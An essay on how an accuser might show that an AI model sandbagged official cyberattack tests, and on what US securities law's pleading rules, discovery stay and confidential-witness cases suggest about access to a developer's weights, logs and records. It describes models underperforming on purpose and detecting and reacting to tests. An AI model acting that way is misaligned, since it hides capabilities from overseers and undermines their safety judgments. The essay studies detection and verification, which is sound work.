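# Inferring AI deception before access to weights, logs and training records

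## What an accuser must prove and who holds the evidence

An AI deception claim is an allegation that an AI system or its developer misled the people whose job is to check it. The accuser may be a state, an international body or a private party. It can usually observe what the system does and read what the developer publishes, but the developer holds the records that would settle the matter. Investors who sue for securities fraud face the same difficulty. In the United States, they must set out facts that support a strong inference of intent before they can demand documents. It is still an open question whether an international accuser should have to meet a similar standard before an AI developer must disclose its records, and how that requirement would affect the chances of catching a deceptive model and deterring future ones.

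Suppose a company in State B builds a model. Official testers, whose report other governments rely on, conclude that it cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help. Three months later, engineers in State A with ordinary paid access watch the model break into a practice network from start to finish. State A alleges that the model hides its skill at cyberattacks from official testers by performing worse on their tests than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

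State A has black-box access, which means it can send the model inputs and read its outputs. It lacks white-box access, the ability to read or alter the model's weights and activations. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. The activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input.

### Two claims in one accusation

State A may mean that the model deceived its overseers, or that the developer knew of the hidden skill and told the testers otherwise. The two claims often go together, but either can be true without the other. A developer can be as unaware of the skill as the testers are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, observed that many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify even for the companies that build them. A developer can also mislead testers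 when the model itself is honest, by withholding an internal test result or giving them a weaker version than the one it sells.

To prove the claim against the model, State A must show three things: that the model had the skill on the day of the official test and did not gain it in a later update, that it performed below that skill, and that the shortfall came from the model's response to being tested rather than from how the testers ran the session. State A can partly establish the first two from outside by rerunning the official tasks, if the testers publish them, and asking whether the version on sale is the one they examined. The model's outputs give only indirect evidence of the third.

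To support a claim against the developer, an accuser must prove what the staff knew, when they knew it, and what they told the testers. The testers have whatever the developer sent them, but the evidence of what the staff knew is in company files, and questioning the model will not show which manager read which report. If the testers work for State B, the model or the developer may have misled State B's government as well, in which case State A would be wrong to accuse State B of the deception.

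### What counts as deception

Many definitions of deception require an intent to mislead, and it is disputed whether a model can have one. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in their survey *AI Deception*, avoid the dispute by defining deception through its effects. In their scheme a signaler sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

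1. the receiver's action brings the signaler an actual or potential benefit;
2. the action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes;
3. the receiver's belief conflicts with the signaler's own.

In the running example, the signal is a failed hacking attempt, the belief is that the model lacks the skill, and the action is to clear the model for release. The survey distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false or unfounded content. Hallucination reflects a lack of capability, and the model gains nothing from the listener's response.

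The definition is useful, but an accuser must still look inside the model to apply it. A model that honestly fails a hacking test also gets released, and the testers who clear it also act reasonably. The honest model and the deceptive one therefore both meet the first two conditions, and only the third, which concerns what the signaler believes, can distinguish them. Chen and colleagues present their criterion as presupposing nothing about intention. That may be right, but it still presupposes that the model has something like a belief and that somebody can find out what it is.

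As a working definition, a model deceives its overseers when its outputs lead them to a false belief, it has information that contradicts that belief, and it uses that information to produce the misleading outputs. This definition doesn't require consciousness or a human-like motive. It excludes honest error, because a model that fails because it lacks skill has no contrary information to use. It also excludes open refusal, even if testers mistakenly record a model that declined to attempt an attack as "unable".

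State A's evidence could easily have an honest explanation. The testers may have given the model poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 survey of research needs that drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes gaps between test results and actual capabilities as normal. Test results can depend heavily on how testers set up the system, people often discover unexpected capabilities after release, and the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on what the model might do. A low score in spring and a successful break-in in summer is therefore roughly what one would expect from immature testing, even without deception.

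The same survey also reports that some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly, which gives State A some reason for its suspicion. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much of this awareness in one of Anthropic's Claude models that it concluded its own tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A clean test report is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be, but it is not evidence of deception.

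### What the developer holds

Internal evidence consists of the model's weights and activations, its logs, and the records of its training. Each bears differently on the two claims.

| Internal evidence | Did the model deceive? | Did the developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Whether the model registered that it was under test; whether it had the skill when it failed | Very little on their own |
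| Logs: inputs, outputs, written reasoning, use of tools | Whether the model did the same tasks successfully elsewhere, or wrote about holding back | Whether staff ran or read those sessions before the official test |
| Training records: data, reward signals, saved earlier versions, internal test results and staff notes on them | When the skill appeared; whether training rewarded low scores on such tests | Who received results that contradict what the developer told the testers |

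Activations matter because they may carry the contrary information that the definition requires. Chen and colleagues describe methods that compare a model's internal values during deceptive and non-deceptive behaviour and look for features associated with deception. Investigators with access to the weights can also run a more direct experiment, in which they alter the model slightly and repeat the test. Casper and colleagues list this technique among the ways to avoid underestimating a model. If a small change brings out expert hacking, the model probably had the skill already, since a small change is unlikely to have taught it. The investigators would still have to show why the skill did not appear in the original test.

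Access would not settle everything. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged that techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for verifying those workings to other parties. It was more hopeful about verifying how much computing power a developer used and where, the source of the training data, and whether the developer followed its declared procedures for safety tests. If that is right, access may reverse which of the two claims is harder to prove. From outside, State A has some behaviour to support its claim against the model but almost nothing on what the staff knew. With access, it could find a dated test report much more easily than it could prove what the model "believed".

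Because the developer under suspicion keeps the records, an accuser must also decide whether to trust what it hands over. The Board names four routes to verification: audits by people, software trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what a computer did, and protection for employees who speak up. It adds that states may resist these measures because verification can leak strategic information, and State B could raise that objection in good faith. Technical measures might lessen the concern. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. They report that methods for building such secure facilities exist, but that practice lags behind what is possible.

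### From suspicion to finding

An accusation of this type has four steps. It begins with a suspicion, here raised by the break-in that State A's engineers watched. State A must then meet the access threshold, which is what an accuser must show before it may see internal evidence. If it does, State A or a neutral inspector gains access to some or all of what the developer holds. The last step is a finding that the model deceived, that the developer knew, or neither.

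The threshold for granting access is separate from the final finding about what happened, and modest evidence may be enough to meet it. The reason for the model's poor score is the fact State A is least able to establish from outside, and access might reveal it. Requiring proof of that reason before granting access would block true accusations as well as false ones. A regime could also require no evidence and admit inspectors on request or on a fixed schedule, but this would reduce secrecy and allow more groundless accusations.

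Two rates describe how well a test or procedure sorts deceptive models from honest ones. The detection rate is the share of deceptive models it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest models it flags. If 10 of 100 models are deceptive, and a procedure flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 honest ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Fewer than half of the 17 flagged models are deceptive. If only 10 of 1,000 models are deceptive, the same rates produce 8 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. A flag from such a procedure would be poor grounds for sanctions, but it might be a good reason to look more closely.

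### Where international rules stand

The closest text to a rule that State A could invoke is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is not binding. It comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together leading scientists from several countries, and it sets five red lines, or limits that no AI system should cross. One rules out systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Another rules out any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. State A's allegation would fall under both if the hidden skill is serious enough.

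The deception line covers only the claim against the model. It treats designers as victims, so a developer that lies to a regulator about an honest model does not cross it. One suspicious test result would not be enough either, because the line includes the word "consistently". The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, the opposite of US securities law. Developers must demonstrate convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. State A would then have to prove nothing. But developers may be unable to meet that burden. Casper and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and they still listed clear, workable red lines for loss of control as a research priority.

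The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It was launched at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent figures have since backed it. The Call endorses no particular red line. Its examples include the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure and the use of systems that pass themselves off as human, but not the deception of regulators. The organisers suggest a verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but don't specify what an accuser would have to show it. Their concrete proposals for the end of 2026 fell short of such an agreement: a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement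 launching them.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding agreement on such lines. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty that commits its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, the Call's organisers note that it does not regulate the technology itself.

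The autumn's diplomacy produced appeals and principles. On 9 November seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a text in Paris supporting independent evaluations, but the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, described the summit's closing text as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The principles that King Charles and several AI companies presented on 4 December are not intended to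 prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

The nearest date for something firmer is November 2027, when British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester, the Associated Press reported in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Recent talks on autonomous weapons are a reason for caution about such dates. Nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, but the Geneva forum needs every member's consent. The United States, Israel, Russia and other arms producers objected, which led to two more years of talks, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). For now State A has no treaty under which to demand the developer's records, so the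 question is what a future regime should require of an accuser, and at which step.

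## How US securities law requires an inference of intent before discovery

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, American investors who accuse a company of fraud must present some evidence of their own before they can obtain any from the company. The rule applies only to private suits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the markets, can obtain a company's records before investors who suspect the same fraud can.

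Weiss (1996), in *The New Securities Fraud Pleading Requirement*, gives a simplified version of the typical suit. A company makes an encouraging public statement and later contradicts it, and its share price falls sharply. Someone who bought shares in between can easily say who made the first statement, when, and how much money she lost, but she usually can't say whether the company knew the truth at the time. If a bank's bad debts jump, for example, the bank may have hidden them earlier, or the local property market may have collapsed after the first statement. The bank controls the files that would probably show which happened.

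If an investor argues only that the company "must have known," courts call this pleading "fraud by hindsight" and uniformly reject it, as Weiss noted in *Pleading Securities Fraud* (2001).

### What the complaint must contain

In most civil suits in US federal courts, the plaintiff's complaint needs only a short, plain statement of the claim, and discovery can follow. *Heightened Pleading and Discovery Stays* (Sale, 1997) gives the example of a woman who sues an employer for rejecting her because of her sex. She can allege the discrimination in general terms, then demand the company's notes on each candidate and its hiring statistics, and question the people who made the decision. She needs that internal information to prove her case, but Sale argues that a securities plaintiff needs similar information earlier, to write an acceptable complaint.

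The Act's requirements now appear in the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–4*. A plaintiff who alleges fraud must do two things:

1. She must identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. If she is relying on "information and belief", which means that she believes the allegation but has no first-hand knowledge of it, she must also give all the facts behind the belief.
2. For each act or omission, she must "state with particularity facts giving rise to a strong inference" that the defendant had the required state of mind.

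That state of mind is scienter, which the Supreme Court has defined as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The Court has left open whether recklessness is enough. All the federal appeals courts had accepted recklessness by the time Weiss surveyed them in 1996, but they required much more than carelessness. Under the most common definition, a defendant is reckless if he departs so far from ordinary care that the danger of misleading investors is either known to him or too obvious to miss.

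A court can dismiss a case for lack of supporting facts before it considers intent. In July 1995 Silicon Graphics, a computer maker, announced a new workstation and said it would ship in volume by the end of September. The following January the company admitted that a shortage of a key chip had kept it from filling orders. Investors sued, alleging that internal reports, including a "Stop Ship" report, had warned senior managers of the chip problem by mid-September. If the managers did receive those warnings, their later reassurances were probably lies.

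Two of the three appeals judges refused to credit the reports because the complaint didn't give their dates, authors or recipients. The third judge, James Browning, objected that nobody could expect such details before discovery. He thought the allegations, if accepted, clearly supported a strong inference that the managers knew their statements were false. Weiss agreed with the majority. He argued that a skilled lawyer could have guessed that a large company has a system for reporting production problems, and could have written the same allegation without speaking to anyone inside. His worry is reasonable, but a plaintiff who has heard of a real report and can't name its author will fail the same test.

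### The stay and its exceptions

A company that receives such a complaint will normally ask the court to dismiss it. The judge must grant the request if the complaint fails even one of the two requirements. While the request is pending, "all discovery and other proceedings shall be stayed", so the plaintiff has to defend her complaint with what she could find on her own.

The U.S. Code allows two exceptions. A court may permit "particularized" discovery, meaning a specific request rather than a general search, if this is necessary to preserve evidence or to prevent undue prejudice to a party. *Still Divisive* (2009), a Law360 article by Gibson Dunn lawyer Richard Cashman, reports that courts have called this a heavy burden to meet. The only example in the congressional reports was an important witness with a terminal illness, who might die before the court ruled on the motion to dismiss.

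"Undue prejudice" has caused more disagreement, especially when a company has already given the relevant documents to a regulator and giving investors a second copy would take little effort. In late 2008 and early 2009, two judges in the same New York district considered this argument in suits against the banks UBS and Wachovia over auction-rate securities, whose interest rates reset at regular auctions. The same lawyers made the same arguments for the plaintiffs in both suits. One judge refused the investors the documents that UBS had given to regulators, while the other ordered Wachovia to hand its documents over, partly because the investors needed them to decide whether to continue after Wachovia had settled with the regulators.

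Most courts that Cashman discusses took the stricter view. They reasoned that every stay causes delay, so delay alone can't be undue prejudice, and that the statute makes no exception for documents that are cheap to copy. Some refused because the plaintiffs might use the documents to improve their complaint, and one appeals court held that a judge may not lift the stay for that purpose. Under this reasoning, an investor can't obtain a company document by arguing that she needs it to satisfy the pleading rule. The law firm Proskauer, by contrast, wrote that courts had not strictly enforced the stay. Cashman's article lists decisions on both sides but doesn't count them, so it can't show how often plaintiffs succeed.

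The company must keep its records in the meantime. Once a party has actual notice of the allegations, it must treat every relevant document and data file as if its opponent had already requested it. A court can sanction a party that wilfully fails to do so. This duty protects evidence that the plaintiff may see later, but doesn't help her write the complaint. It also doesn't cover records that the company deleted before it learned of the allegations.

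The SEC reported that many plaintiffs were filing parallel suits in state courts, apparently to avoid the stay. The statute now allows a federal court to halt discovery in a state case when necessary to protect its own proceedings.

### What plaintiffs can find without discovery

A plaintiff can still gather a good deal from outside the company. The most common materials are:

- The company's own statements, which often establish that something was wrong with an earlier claim but rarely when managers learned of it.
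- Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that it has already published. A restatement is strong evidence that the first figures were wrong, although the cause may have been an honest error.
- Share sales by insiders. An executive who sold heavily just before the bad news had a reason to delay it.
- Regulators' findings and papers from other lawsuits. Weiss describes one group of investors who used a company's own court filings to argue that it had no reasonable hope of recovering royalty payments which it still counted as an asset.
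- Reconstructions by outside experts, who estimate from public data what the company's internal figures must have been. These can cast doubt on a public statement, but someone must still connect the true figures to the executive who made it.

Plaintiffs also rely on current and former employees, whom complaints often leave unnamed. Their accounts matter because the hardest element to plead is what the speaker knew, and most public material bears instead on whether a statement was false.

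A suit against Cell Pathways, a drug company, shows how easily an innocent explanation can fit public facts. In February 1999 the company announced that a trial of its drug for a rare intestinal condition had found no statistically significant benefit. In June it disclosed that only 34 of the 65 patients who completed the trial had met the entry criteria. Relying entirely on the company's statements, investors claimed that the company had recklessly designed a flawed trial and concealed the flaws. The trial judge let the case proceed. Weiss thought this was plainly a mistake, because the facts suggested carelessness at most and the company had every reason to want a sound trial. Including patients without the condition would only make its drug look worse.

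Evidence that a plaintiff looked for but could not find may also be relevant. Before the Act, one appeals court required less detail when only the defendant had the facts, but it expected plaintiffs to search public sources first and describe their efforts. In his 1996 article, Weiss recommended that judges keep part of this approach. An account of the search, the facts it produced and the records the plaintiff could not get would help a judge decide how much weight to give the evidence. Weiss did not think a diligent search could replace evidence of intent.

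### The Tellabs complaint, from suspicion to ruling

The leading case on how strong the inference must be is *Tellabs v. Makor*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2007. Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks. According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, shareholders alleged that from December 2000 its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, told investors that demand for the company's main product was growing when it was falling, and that a new product was ready for delivery when it wasn't. They also accused him of misrepresenting one quarter's results and issuing inflated revenue forecasts.

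Tellabs gave the first public sign of trouble in March 2001, when it modestly reduced its sales forecast. On 19 June it disclosed that demand for its main product had dropped significantly. The next day its shares, which had traded as high as $67 since the previous December, fell to $15.87. Shareholders had lost money and suspected deception, and they sued in December 2002.

The trial judge dismissed the shareholders' first complaint because it did not separate what each executive knew, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd*. She let them file another, which cited 27 confidential sources and added detail about Notebaert's state of mind. The judge found that the second complaint adequately alleged misleading statements but not intent, and she dismissed the case for good.

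The judge noted that the shareholders did not claim Notebaert had sold shares during the period. They said that he attended meetings and joined regular calls about the products, as any active chief executive would, but did not say what he had learned from them. They also accused Tellabs of "channel stuffing", or flooding customers with products they did not want. The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with several of the practices they described, such as offering discounts to encourage customers to buy early.

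An appeals court revived the suit in 2006. It asked only whether a reasonable person could infer intent from the alleged facts, and thought one could. The court found it hard to believe that the chief executive could honestly have thought the new product was available if it was not.

The Supreme Court held that this test was too lenient. A judge must assume that the alleged facts are true, consider them together, and compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. The complaint survives only if a reasonable person would find the inference of intent "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference". A plaintiff doesn't have to allege a motive such as personal profit, though one can weigh heavily in her favor, and vague or missing details count against her.

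Under this test, a case can proceed when the guilty and innocent explanations are equally plausible. Justice Antonin Scalia thought Congress couldn't have meant that by a "strong" inference. If a jade falcon were stolen from a room that only A and B could enter, he asked, would there be a strong inference that B was the thief? He would have required guilt to be the more plausible explanation, although he doubted that this would change many results, since exact ties are rare. The majority replied that the police and the falcon's owner would find the inference against B strong enough to justify further investigation. It was therefore treating the pleading rule as a test of whether to investigate further, rather than whether B was guilty.

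Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, would have used probable cause, the standard used in criminal investigations. He wrote that defendants, like criminal suspects, should not have to hand over private papers without it, but he found it unlikely that Congress wanted to make a civil case harder to begin than a criminal one. He considered the 27 sources enough for probable cause. The majority sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the complaint met its new test. More than six years after the first reduced forecast, no court had decided whether Notebaert had lied, because the judges had ruled only on whether the shareholders' allegations were good enough for the case to continue.

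### Why Congress chose this order, and who objected

Congress gave two main reasons for the Act, which Weiss quotes from the report that accompanied the final bill. Lawyers were routinely suing "without regard to any underlying culpability of the issuer", in the faint hope that discovery would turn up a case. Discovery also cost companies so much that they often settled meritless claims. Senator Orrin Hatch, who supported the bill, complained in the Congressional Record (1995) of lawyers using class actions "to force settlements on parties that have done no wrong".

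The second reason is that settling can cost an innocent company less than winning, even if the plaintiffs' lawyers act in good faith. Suppose the company expects to spend $8 million on discovery and a trial, and the plaintiffs offer to settle for $5 million. Settling would save it $3 million. Weiss notes that this assumes the company doesn't expect its payment to attract further suits. Defendants usually spend far more than plaintiffs on such cases, so the threat of discovery gives even a weak claim some value. Congress added that investors ultimately bear the cost of these settlements.

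The evidence for speculative suits was less clear. Sale collected the figures that senators cited in the debate. Supporters cited a study in which lawyers had filed 21% of fraud cases within 48 hours of a fall in the share price, which left little time to investigate. An opponent cited a study of 589 stocks that had fallen by more than 20% in five days, in which investors had sued over only 3%. Both figures could be true, because the first measures how quickly lawyers sued when they did sue and the second measures how often a large fall led to a suit, but neither shows how many suits lacked merit.

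Clinton (1995), in *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval*, agreed that frivolous suits hurt innocent companies. He was willing to accept the pleading standard of the federal appeals court in New York, then the strictest in the country, which already required a "strong inference" of intent. But the negotiators who wrote the final bill had deleted an amendment that tied the phrase to that court's decisions, and had said they wanted a stricter standard. Clinton called the result "an unacceptable procedural hurdle to meritorious claims" and feared that defrauded investors would be "tossed out of court before they have a chance to prove their case". The Senate completed the override three days after his veto, by 68 votes to 30, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 104th Congress > Senate > Vote 612* (1995).

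Weiss partly agreed with the objection. He expected the Act to leave somewhat more fraud without a remedy and to spare somewhat more innocent companies the cost of defending themselves. He argued that any pleading rule would block some good complaints and let through some bad ones, because no rule can sort them perfectly at that stage. He doubted that the Act would block many sound claims. Investors in New York had kept suing through years under the "strong inference" standard, and in several recent cases plaintiffs whose first complaint failed had written a second that passed.

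Sale gives a reason to doubt that comparison. In her account, plaintiffs had met the older standards by rewriting their complaints with what they found in discovery. The Act raised the demand for internal facts but removed the means of getting them. She argued that the pleading rule and the stay, if strictly applied, would together lead courts to dismiss virtually all securities fraud suits, including some with merit. If she is right about how the earlier plaintiffs succeeded, their record is weak evidence of what investors could do once the stay was in force.

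Sale's "virtually all" assumes that judges would apply both rules strictly, and few had ruled on them when she wrote. Her argument about the combination doesn't depend on that forecast, because a high pleading standard is much easier to meet if the plaintiff can see some documents first, and a stay does less harm if the standard is low. Weiss conceded that nobody could know how many plaintiffs had given up after a dismissal, or how many of those had a good claim that they could not afford to investigate. Sale proposed repealing the stay and having judges supervise discovery from the start, which would limit companies' costs without requiring investors to plead facts that only the company holds.

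## Confidential witnesses and AI whistleblowers

Investors who can't see a company's files can still talk to people who worked there. Mark (2014) writes in *Recanting Confidential Witnesses in Securities Litigation* that almost every securities class action now relies on such people, which he attributes to the combination of the pleading rule and the discovery stay. Often the only specific allegations of fraud in a complaint come from these unnamed insiders, whom lawyers call confidential witnesses.

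Lawyers can't force an employee to talk at this stage, so they offer secrecy. In the New York City Bar's *Dialogue on the Current Law and Proposals for Reform*, plaintiffs' lawyers reported that many witnesses spoke only after a promise to protect their names. The witnesses feared suspicion from current employers, bad references from former ones and strained relations with colleagues. Federal law forbids a company to punish an employee for assisting a fraud suit, but it doesn't help if other companies in the industry quietly decline to hire that person.

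*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 13% for the media, 13% for industry regulators, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. They had some reason to fear retaliation. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reportedly lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where an insider can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. The study could only count frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and stayed silent.

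### How courts weigh an unnamed source

In *Novak v. Kasaks*, investors alleged that managers of the clothing retailer AnnTaylor knew much of their inventory was nearly worthless and disguised the problem with a scheme called "Box and Hold". The trial judge dismissed the suit, largely because the investors would not name the former employees who were sources for some of their claims.

The Second Circuit (2000), the federal appeals court that covers New York, disagreed. It held that investors need not name their sources if other facts, such as company documents, give an adequate basis for believing the statements were false. If the complaint depends on the sources, it must describe them well enough to make it probable that someone in their position would have the information. The court worried that a general duty to name sources would deter informants and invite retaliation. It also noted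 that the AnnTaylor investors had other evidence, including the company's later admission that its inventories were too high. It sent the case back without deciding whether the complaint was detailed enough.

In a later case that the New York City Bar lawyers cite, the judge applied this test by asking whether a hardware and software design manager would likely know that sales of a computer chip were a "disaster".

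The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, took a harsher view of confidential witnesses soon after the Supreme Court's Tellabs ruling. In *Higginbotham v. Baxter International Inc*, Chief Judge Easterbrook (2007) could not see how to apply that ruling's comparison of guilty and innocent explanations to anonymous accusers, who might hold grudges, lie or not exist. He concluded that judges must discount their accounts, usually steeply. He also thought secrecy did little for the witnesses, because the company would learn their names in discovery anyway. Mark found that most trial courts do let companies learn the names in discovery, though a sizable minority protect them even then.

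Investors suing Baxter had to show that its headquarters in the United States knew managers at its Brazilian subsidiary had invented sales. Their complaint relied on three former employees and two consultants. One of the five supposedly told the chief financial officer about the fraud in the first half of May 2004, but Baxter filed the disputed quarterly report on 10 May. Even if the account was true, the warning may have come after the filing, and naming the witness would not have solved that problem.

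Six months later the Tellabs shareholders returned to the same court and won. Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Right v. Tellabs Incorporated*, accepted the complaint's 26 unnamed sources, though he would have preferred names. Their jobs put them in a position to know first-hand that customers were returning the main product and that the new one was failing customers' tests. They gave convincing detail, and several confirmed one another. Posner also compared the two products' importance to Tellabs with that of Windows to Microsoft, so he found it "exceedingly unlikely" that nobody in senior management knew the truth about them.

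Posner added that a complaint can support a strong inference against a company without identifying the person who lied. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none, officials senior enough to know the claim was false must have approved the announcement. Someone accusing an AI developer could argue the same way if the developer told official testers that its main model lacked a skill its own engineers used every day.

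Lawyers disagree about how much of the steep discount survived. In *Balancing the Scales* (2009), Keller and Stocker, who represent investors, read the second Tellabs ruling as a retreat to the New York approach. Mark thinks the discount is "alive and well", since the Chicago court restated it in 2013. According to the law firm Troutman (2022), the appeals court in Philadelphia considers how detailed each account is, how the source knew, whether other facts support the account and whether it is plausible. The approaches may differ less in practice than they sound, because a judge who followed *Novak* would also give little weight to someone described only as a consultant.

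### Witnesses who take it back

A judge can test whether a confidential witness, as described in a complaint, would know the facts, but not whether the description is true. In April 2009 the wings of Boeing's new 787 Dreamliner failed a stress test. Executives kept saying that the plane would fly in June, then cancelled the flight on 23 June. The shares fell by more than 10% in two days, and investors sued. Their first complaint referred to internal emails without identifying a source, and the judge dismissed it. Their second described a source as a Boeing chief engineer with direct access to the test files, and the judge allowed it to proceed.

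Boeing then found the engineer. He had worked for a contractor, not Boeing, and when Boeing's lawyers questioned him under oath, he denied almost everything in the complaint. He said he had worked on a later version of the plane and had never seen the emails. The investors' lawyers first spoke to him six months after they filed the second complaint. Their investigator had told them that she couldn't verify his account and that the superiors he named did not match what she could learn about Boeing's chain of command.

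The trial judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the engineer had lied or the investigator had misreported him. Posner (2013), in *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. The Boeing Company*, upheld the dismissal and told the trial court to consider penalties for the lawyers. The trial court later imposed them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Robbins Geller Sanctioned Over Use of False Witness in Case Against Boeing*. The source, as described, would probably have passed the New York test, because a chief engineer with access to the files would be likely to know their contents.

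A suit against Lockheed Martin shows that a witness's retraction, rather than the original account, can be false. Investors accused the defence company of hiding problems in its information systems division, and their complaint relied heavily on confidential witnesses. After Lockheed learned the witnesses' names and questioned them, it told the court that several had withdrawn their accounts. The judge ordered five of the witnesses to testify before him. Two confirmed the substance of what the complaint attributed to them, and three denied it (Rakoff, 2013, *City of Pontiac General Employees' Retirement System v. Lockheed Martin Corp*).

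Telephone records undermined two of the denials. One man had sworn that he spoke to the investors' investigator for only five minutes, but the records showed a second call of at least 50 minutes. A woman who remembered a call of "three, four minutes" had been on the line for more than an hour. Rakoff concluded that the investigator had led some witnesses to state guesses as facts, and that they later felt pressured to deny things they had said.

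The investors' lawyers had also made an error in the complaint. They wrote that, according to one witness, Lockheed's chief executive and finance chief received information directly from the head of the division, but the investigator's notes showed that she had only surmised this. Rakoff had relied on that passage, among other evidence, when he let the case proceed. The investors later asked him to approve a $19.5 million settlement, according to Law360's *City of Pontiac General Employee's Retirement System v. Lockheed Martin Corporation*.

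Rakoff expected the Act and the Tellabs ruling to make such problems "endemic". It is less clear how often witnesses recant. Mark reports that some commentators think recanting is common, but his own review of recent cases suggested it is rarer than they claim. In a suit against the medical device maker Medtronic, a judge compared statements from 13 witnesses with the complaint and found the differences mostly harmless. In another, against BankAtlantic, the judge found no basis for saying that the allegations attributed to five of six witnesses lacked support.

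Mark wants lawyers to take part in the interviews instead of leaving them to investigators. Smollar, who represents investors, replies in *The Struggle Over the Use of Confidential Witnesses* (2014) that a lawyer's presence would frighten some witnesses away, and that a sworn statement would reveal the confidential witness's name. A more modest precaution is to check the wording with the witness before filing. Judge Engelmayer called this a best practice, if not an ethical duty, in *Public Employees Retirement System of Mississippi v. Millennial Media, Inc* (2015). Lawyers in that case had used 11 interviewees as confidential witnesses without telling them, which he thought "treated these people shabbily", according to Steptoe's *Judge Engelmayer Lawyers Using Confidential Witnesses in Complaints Should Confirm Their Testimony*.

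### Insiders and an expert against NVIDIA

Investors can also combine insiders' accounts with an outside estimate. NVIDIA's investors accused the chipmaker of hiding how much of its 2017 and 2018 revenue came from cryptocurrency miners, whose demand could collapse quickly. The investors had no internal documents with the true figures, so they relied on two other sources. Former employees described sales data and reports that executives could see, and a consultancy called Prysm estimated the miners' share from outside information.

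The trial judge dismissed the complaint, but two of three appeals judges revived the case in 2023. They considered Prysm's work reliable enough when combined with the other allegations, partly because an independent study by RBC Capital Markets had reached similar results. The third judge objected to Prysm's analysis. However, the only internal study that the complaint specifically described supported NVIDIA's statements, since it indicated that a new product designed for miners was meeting most of their demand.

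According to Ballotpedia's *NVIDIA Corp. v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB*, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether investors who rely on internal documents must plead what those documents contain, and whether an expert's opinion can substitute for specific facts showing that a statement was false. The Court heard arguments but answered neither question. The Supreme Court's *NVIDIA Corporation v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB* (2024) is a single sentence, dated 11 December, that dismisses the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning the Court should not have taken it. The dismissal left the investors' victory in place and let the case continue into discovery, according to BCLP's *U.S. Supreme court again changes its mind* (2024).

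The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported NVIDIA, objected in its *NVIDIA Corp. v E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB* (2024) that investors could now replace facts with a hired expert's later speculation. The RBC study partly answers this objection because its authors did not work for the investors. The investors still needed the former employees to show what executives knew. State A could build a similar case by asking outside researchers to measure the model's skill at cyberattacks and by finding an engineer who knew what the developer's managers had seen.

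### What an AI insider can and cannot know

Such an engineer could be an excellent witness against the developer. She might have run an internal test in which the model broke into a network, reported the result to a manager, and later read that the developer had told the official testers the opposite. Other employees might know that staff had seen successful attacks in the logs. Because these are ordinary facts about documents, dates and conversations, State A could ask when the report was sent and who received it, and an inspector could later look for it.

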